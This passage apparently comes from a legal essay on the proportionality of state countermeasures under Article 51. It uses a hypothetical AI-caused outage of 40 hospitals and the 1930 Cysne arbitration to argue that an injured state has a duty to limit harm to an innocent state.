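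The duty matters most for countermeasures after a large injury. Suppose the AI system had cut off 40 of the acting state's hospitals for two weeks, or 560 hospital-days, and H's hospitals had working backups. Option 2 would then cause far less harm than the acting state had suffered, and Article 51 does not expressly require that state to use option 1 instead, even if option 1 would work just as well. The award against Mexico suggests that the state should use option 1. The *Cysne* arbitration of 1930 supports this less firmly. The tribunal accepted that reprisals may affect people from an innocent state but expected the injured state to try to avoid or limit such effects. Margulies would turn that expectation into an obligation, which could spare 1,200 customers three days offline.
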